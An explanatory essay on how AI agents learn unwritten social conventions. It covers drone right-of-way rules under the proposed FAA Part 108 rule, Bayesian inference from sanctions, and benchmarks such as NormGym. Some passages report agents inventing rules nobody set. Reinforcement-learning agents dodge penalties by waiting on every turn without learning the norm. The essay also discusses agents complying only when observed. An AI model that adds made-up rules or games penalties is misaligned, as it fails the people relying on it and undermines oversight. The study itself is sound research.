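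This planner represents a situation using only its own aircraft's position and heading, so it cannot decide which aircraft should land first. SoRTS adds that ability through its predictor. Navarro and colleagues note that a temporal-logic rule could replace their reference path.

Neither planner uses the radio, although the group has worked on that separately. *Challenges in Close-Proximity Safe and Seamless Operation of Manned and Unmanned Aircraft* (Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator demonstration in which a human pilot mistakenly heads for the wrong end of the runway and announces it. The AI pilot determines that the other end is preferable and announces that it will land there. The human changes course and says so, and both land in the same direction. The researchers argue that autonomous aircraft should fit in with the rules and conventions pilots already use,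 rather than the airspace adapting to the aircraft.

### Who yields when a drone meets a crewed aircraft

American regulators have proposed that some pilots should adapt to drones instead. The rule, known as Part 108, would cover drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, mostly at low altitude, on jobs such as deliveries. Current rules require small drones to give way to all other aircraft. Under the proposal of August 2025, a Part 108 drone would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft by default. According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the drone would have to yield only if the crewed aircraft was

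- broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative device;
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports; or
- over an area in the highest category of population density.

A pilot landing at Butler would therefore keep the right of way even without a transmitter, but a pilot without one who was spraying crops far from any airport would have to give way.

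These are still proposals. The FAA sent its final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026, and Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that its contents were not yet public. The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Ryan also mentions a Government Accountability Office report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. A new FAA programme will examine drone operations at airports and in controlled airspace (Daleo (2026), *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

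More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments on the proposal discussed the right of way. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) objects that the proposal would base priority on equipment, whereas existing rules give it to the less manoeuvrable aircraft. Unlike aeroplanes, many drones can stop and hover. AOPA also cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study, which estimated that pilots would spot small drones far less than half the time, and the smallest less than 10 per cent of the time. Drones would not broadcast ADS-B either, according to an Experimental Aircraft Association analysis quoted in General Aviation News (2025). I think the difficulty of detecting drones is the most serious objection, because pilots cannot give way to a drone they don't know is there.

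The equipment rule could also create the kind of mismatch that conventions are supposed to prevent. If a pilot's transmitter fails without warning, the pilot still expects the drone to yield, but the drone receives no signal and proceeds as if it had the right of way. AOPA warns that ADS-B equipment does fail and that terrain can block its signals at low altitude. When the FAA reopened the proposal for comment in January 2026, it asked whether the alternative devices could alert pilots when the devices stopped working.

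AOPA wants every drone flying under the rule to be able to detect and avoid all crewed aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. Ten organisations, including groups for balloonists, parachutists and agricultural pilots, signed AOPA's *Manned Aviation Statement of Alignment Regarding Part 108* (2025), which says that crewed aircraft must always keep the right of way. That would be easier for pilots to remember because it would not depend on their equipment or the airspace.

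The main argument against detecting aircraft that do not broadcast is cost. Some commenters told the FAA that the technology would be prohibitively expensive and that nobody had adequately proved its safety value. Others thought the only workable solution was to require transmitters on crewed aircraft at low altitude. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the burden on pilots. AOPA replies that drone operators should bear the expense because they are newcomers to the airspace.

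## Learning a convention from other people's reactions

An agent may enter a community whose conventions don't appear in any rulebook, reward or recording it has had access to. New employees are often in that position, and they manage by watching their colleagues and noticing what annoys them. An agent could likewise learn from what people do and how they react to each other and to the agent.

### How much a sighting or a horn is worth

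Suppose that a self-driving car arrives in a hill town where drivers may have a rule that the car going downhill waits at a narrow gap. The car has no idea whether the rule exists, so it starts from even odds. If the rule exists, downhill drivers wait 90 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, they still wait half the time, since somebody has to. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after each piece of evidence:

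new odds = old odds × P(evidence | rule) / P(evidence | no rule)

Each downhill driver who waits multiplies the odds that the rule holds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Four such drivers multiply them by 1.8⁴, or about 10.5, so the car should then be 91 per cent sure of the rule.

Other people's reactions can be stronger evidence of a convention than seeing someone follow it. Suppose there may be a rule that downhill drivers wait, and that a downhill driver who doesn't wait gets honked at with probability 0.6 if the rule exists and 0.05 if it doesn't. If the car fails to wait and somebody honks, the odds that the rule exists rise twelvefold. A car that started at even odds should then be about 92 per cent sure of the rule.

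| Evidence, starting from even odds | Odds multiplied by | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One driver waits | 1.8 | 64% |
| Four drivers wait | 10.5 | 91% |
| The car goes and somebody honks | 12 | 92% |
| The car goes and nobody honks | 0.42 | 30% |
| Another driver goes and somebody honks | 2.4 | 71% |
| Another driver goes and nobody honks | 0.08 | 8% |

A horn aimed at another driver is weaker evidence of a rule than one aimed at the car, because few local drivers would have gone if the rule existed. The car's own decision to go is not evidence against the rule, since the car did not know the rule. If the other driver was obviously a stranger too, the horn would count for the full factor of twelve.

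These figures assume that the car has accurate estimates of how people behave with and without the rule. If downhill drivers would wait 90 per cent of the time anyway, perhaps because they see the other car sooner, their waiting is no evidence that the rule exists. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) gives an example from earlier work in which animals in a dry landscape all drink at the same water source without any norm about where to drink. Anagnou and Salge count a shared behaviour as a norm only if community members' reactions keep it in place and a similar community could have settled on a different one.

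### Why pointless rules can be informative

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, and silly if it does not. A speed limit is important and a dress code is silly, however much it means to the people who follow it. (A rule about which side of the road to use is arbitrary, but important in this sense.)

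One example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke even the feathers, use only dark ones, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine trips in one season, they took 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that learned arrow-making by watching them might drop the useless steps. But the Awá mock the one man who uses bright feathers and much longer arrows, which is good evidence that these steps are rules and not just habits.

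Silly rules can help people judge whether their group still enforces the important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents. In each encounter, a rule applies and a bystander either punishes breaches or does not. If the rule is important, the agent it protects gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Agents can therefore expect to gain from membership only if more than half the members punish, and they leave when they no longer expect to gain.

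In one experiment, 60 per cent of members were punishers, but a shock had left everyone unsure of the proportion. Each agent began as if it had seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. If its first two bystanders did not punish, its estimate fell to 30 per cent (1.2/4), and it might leave a group worth staying in. An agent that began as if it had seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers would lower its estimate only to 58 per cent after seeing the same two bystanders.

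When nine in ten encounters involve silly rules, an agent sees ten bystanders for each important encounter, so it can learn at little risk whether most of the group will punish violations. About 75 per cent of such groups lasted 250 time steps, with 50 members on average, provided that signalling a willingness to punish was a very small burden. With fewer silly rules, even the groups that survived lost most of their members. When punishers were in the minority, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, as they should. In groups that were already sure of their punishers, however, silly rules were only a burden.

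An agent that treats all rules alike will expect dress codes to vary as little from place to place as speed limits do, and it will not know which rules to give up first when it cannot keep them all. Ignoring silly rules may also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether human drivers would have less evidence of what their community enforces if large numbers of self-driving cars ignored such rules.

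*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that had to learn both to comply and to punish. The agents foraged for berries. One kind was poisonous, but the illness came too late for them to connect it easily with the berry. They avoided the berry better when it was taboo, meaning other agents punished anyone who ate it. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the group's returns further because it helped agents learn to enforce and comply in general.

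In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent could see all the sanctions in its group. Each agent had a classifier that sorted behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a built-in motive to punish what the group punished. Social norms emerged among these agents.

### Evidence without sanctions

An agent can learn some rules even where nobody punishes anyone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, placed a newcomer among three experienced agents in a simulated orchard beside a river. The agents eat apples for reward, and the apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. The experienced agents follow five norms, one of which requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river when more than 30 per cent of it is dirty.

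The newcomer considers 68 possible norms. For each one, it works out how an agent pursuing its own reward would act if the norm applied, and updates its belief much as the car does in the hill town. So when an agent passes up an apple within easy reach, the newcomer treats that as evidence of a rule against taking it.

The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error had needed millions. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it had adopted were real. In some runs it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty. The others never did this, but only because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. The newcomer was also only 40 per cent sure that farmers had to pay their cleaner. The farmers had to chase the cleaner to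 pay, and the newcomer often took their difficulty as a sign that no such norm existed.

People also leave evidence behind in the places they use. In Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, a robot has to cross a room that contains a vase. Nobody has told it to avoid the vase, but a person has been walking around the room and the vase is still whole. The robot considers what that person might have wanted and calculates how likely the present state would be in each case:

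P(present state | preferences) = Σ P(path | preferences)

The sum covers every path the person could have taken that ends in the present state. Suppose she has made ten trips and half the convenient routes run through the vase. The vase would have survived with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, if she did not care about it, and almost certainly if she did. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the similar example of an untrodden carpet next to a paved path.

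In small simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase. It also harvested apples without instructions after finding two in a basket. But it broke a vase that stood far from any route the person would have taken. That vase would have survived whatever she wanted, so its survival gave the robot no evidence of her preferences. Shah and colleagues supplied the robot with a complete model of its world and a list of features to consider. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used learned models instead, and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state.

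Some of the norms that planners broke in NormAct could leave traces like these, such as a mop hanging in its usual place, but the order in which people go through a narrow gap leaves no visible trace.

### NormGym: learning an arbitrary norm in a café

Normative competence is the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust both what one does and what one punishes. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for this ability using norms they could not have known beforehand.

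A newcomer enters a simulated café with two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It is one of six to ten agents who must all follow the same hidden norm. The benchmark has 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, or queuing in a zigzag. The simulation lets agents break the norm, but one that does is marked with a red X for one turn and loses 20 points, twice the reward for an errand.

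The newcomer has 200 turns to learn the norm. At least one other agent ignores it, so there are breaches to observe. On each turn, the newcomer sees the scene, chooses a move and writes down what it believes the norm to be. Its final belief then stays fixed through three tests in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a bank or library. The shortest route in every test breaks the norm, so an agent that just takes the shortest route cannot comply by accident. Joint success requires completing both errands without a breach, while task success ignores breaches and gives half credit for completing only one errand.

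| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new place | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% | 3.0–49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best person for each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

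GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. The human figures are the best result for each norm rather than the average, so they show only that people can do the tasks.

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 turns and then stalled, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving marks. Beliefs improved most after a model's own breaches, less after other agents' breaches, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. Over 56 turns it saw others make 173 such moves without receiving a mark, but it gave up the belief only when it received a mark itself. Most of the human participants reported relying on watching others, either alone or in combination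 with their own breaches.

In NormGym, agents receive a mark for every breach and for nothing else, so an ideal learner would learn about as much from another agent's mark as from its own. The models did not, and the prompt format may be part of the reason. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt's text pointed out the newcomer's own marks, while other agents' marks appeared in the picture. The model's record of recent turns also noted only whether the newcomer had received a mark. However, the main text describes a written summary of the scene that included everyone's marks.

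The models also inferred rules that did not exist, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer did. In Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 per cent of the separate rules were neither part of the norm nor implied by it. In one case it correctly described a bent queue but added a nonexistent rule that agents had to keep certain areas clear.

Li and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best method trained it both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53.4 to 83.6 per cent, but its joint success in the full task only from zero to 13.7 per cent. After training, its beliefs still hardly changed when it watched others. A larger model might gain more, since this one completed fewer than half of the errands.

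### Reading the Room: when silence is the sanction

People often show disapproval just by going quiet. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team at Johns Hopkins University, uses silence as the sanction. A newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, discusses 50 difficult multiple-choice questions with two established agents. The established agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows their norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The 48 norms include adding a star, opening with the invented word "gramblix" and writing "drendal" instead of "and". The newcomer mostly watches at first and increasingly takes part as the discussions go on.

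Newcomers that had only a record of past discussions to learn from rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. The researchers therefore added a component that studied the discussions and edited the newcomer's messages to fit. Messages then followed the norm 69 per cent of the time when the component used Gemma 4 31B, but only 36 per cent with Qwen3 8B and 35 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. Norms that required a symbol or a fixed phrase were the easiest to follow, and those that required an exact count were especially hard.

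Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents individual habits that nobody enforced. Components that followed the norm better also copied more of these habits. In one case the norm required only a lightning symbol, but the component inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Components that took into account which messages had gone unanswered still copied some habits, but fewer.

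A newcomer could separate the norm from the habits by experiment. If exactly one of those four features is required, a message containing two of them will get an answer only when it includes the required one. A second message, containing one of the two features that remain possible, would then identify the required feature. At most two messages would go unanswered.

To make copying a disadvantage, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. They told the newcomer and the component about the limit. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the agents copied unnecessary behaviour despite the disadvantage, whereas children copy pointless actions less when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The evidence is indirect because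 the copying is inferred from the lower scores, not from a count of copied habits. Scores might also have fallen because the sonnets made the norm harder to spot.

A stronger model resisted a similar distraction in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an extra habit that earned no marks, such as using the same exit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. Although it had already mastered these norms, and a red X is a much clearer signal than silence, the result suggests that language models do not always copy indiscriminately.

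### When reactions are dangerous, rare or unfair

An agent that learns mainly from reactions to its own breaches has to break the convention first, and on a road or runway the first result may be a collision. In the hill town, seeing drivers wait five times is stronger evidence of the rule than hearing one horn, so the car could learn it safely by watching. In NormGym, though, the models learned least from watching others comply.

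Sanctions may also be too rare to learn from. Suppose people honk at 5 per cent of breaches if a rule exists, and at 1 per cent of the same manoeuvres if it does not. After ten breaches without a horn, an agent that first thought the rule 50 per cent likely should still think it 40 per cent likely. An agent that only adds up its penalties would have no reason to stop. Rarity affected even the agents that learned without sanctions. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced old agents with new ones, the group passed on a prohibition with lifespans of 50 steps, but lost obligations, which came up less often, even with lifespans of 600 steps.

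*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that how people punish breaches varies substantially across societies, so silence may mean approval in one town and polite disapproval in another. People also react badly to behaviour that breaks no rule. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that unfamiliar behaviour makes people feel bad and therefore less friendly towards whoever is doing it, and cites evidence that angry people punish more. Robotaxis are unfamiliar in many places. If this raised the chance of hearing a horn when there is no rule from 0.05 to 0.3, a car that heard one horn would be only 67 per cent sure of the rule instead of 92 per cent.

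Some sanctions enforce rules that an agent should not learn to uphold. Six of NormGym's norms assign doors or seats by the colour of an agent's shirt, and a model scores well by working out where each group belongs. A model using the same method would learn segregation among people just as readily. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots may also perpetuate norms that people have recently abandoned. If an agent keeps complying with such a norm, newcomers may treat its behaviour as evidence that the norm still holds.

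An agent may learn to avoid sanctions without learning the convention. Li and colleagues trained ordinary reinforcement-learning agents for a million steps on each norm. In the café, penalties for breaches and collisions reduced the agents' task success from 98–100 per cent to 11–16 per cent, while joint success rose only from 7–9 per cent to 8–13 per cent. The penalised agents waited on more than half of their turns, and in about a fifth of the tests they waited on every turn.

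*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes following a norm out of fear of punishment from finding compliance rewarding in itself, and proposes measuring the difference by how much compliance depends on outside rewards. An engineer could test an agent for this by putting it where nobody can react. The difference should matter less for a convention in Lewis's sense, because an agent that breaks one usually does worse even if nobody objects. It matters more for a norm such as returning the mop, where the agent saves work by not complying when nobody notices.

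Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan deal with this by building in the motive. Their agents maximise

own reward − Σ P(norm) × *C*(norm)

where the sum covers every norm the agent breaks, *P* is its belief that the norm exists and *C* is a cost set by the designer. Such an agent has a reason to comply even when nobody is watching. But it also keeps rules that it has inferred by mistake. When the researchers started a group with no norms at all, its members came to agree on several, many of them useless, and the researchers think the built-in cost was probably the reason.
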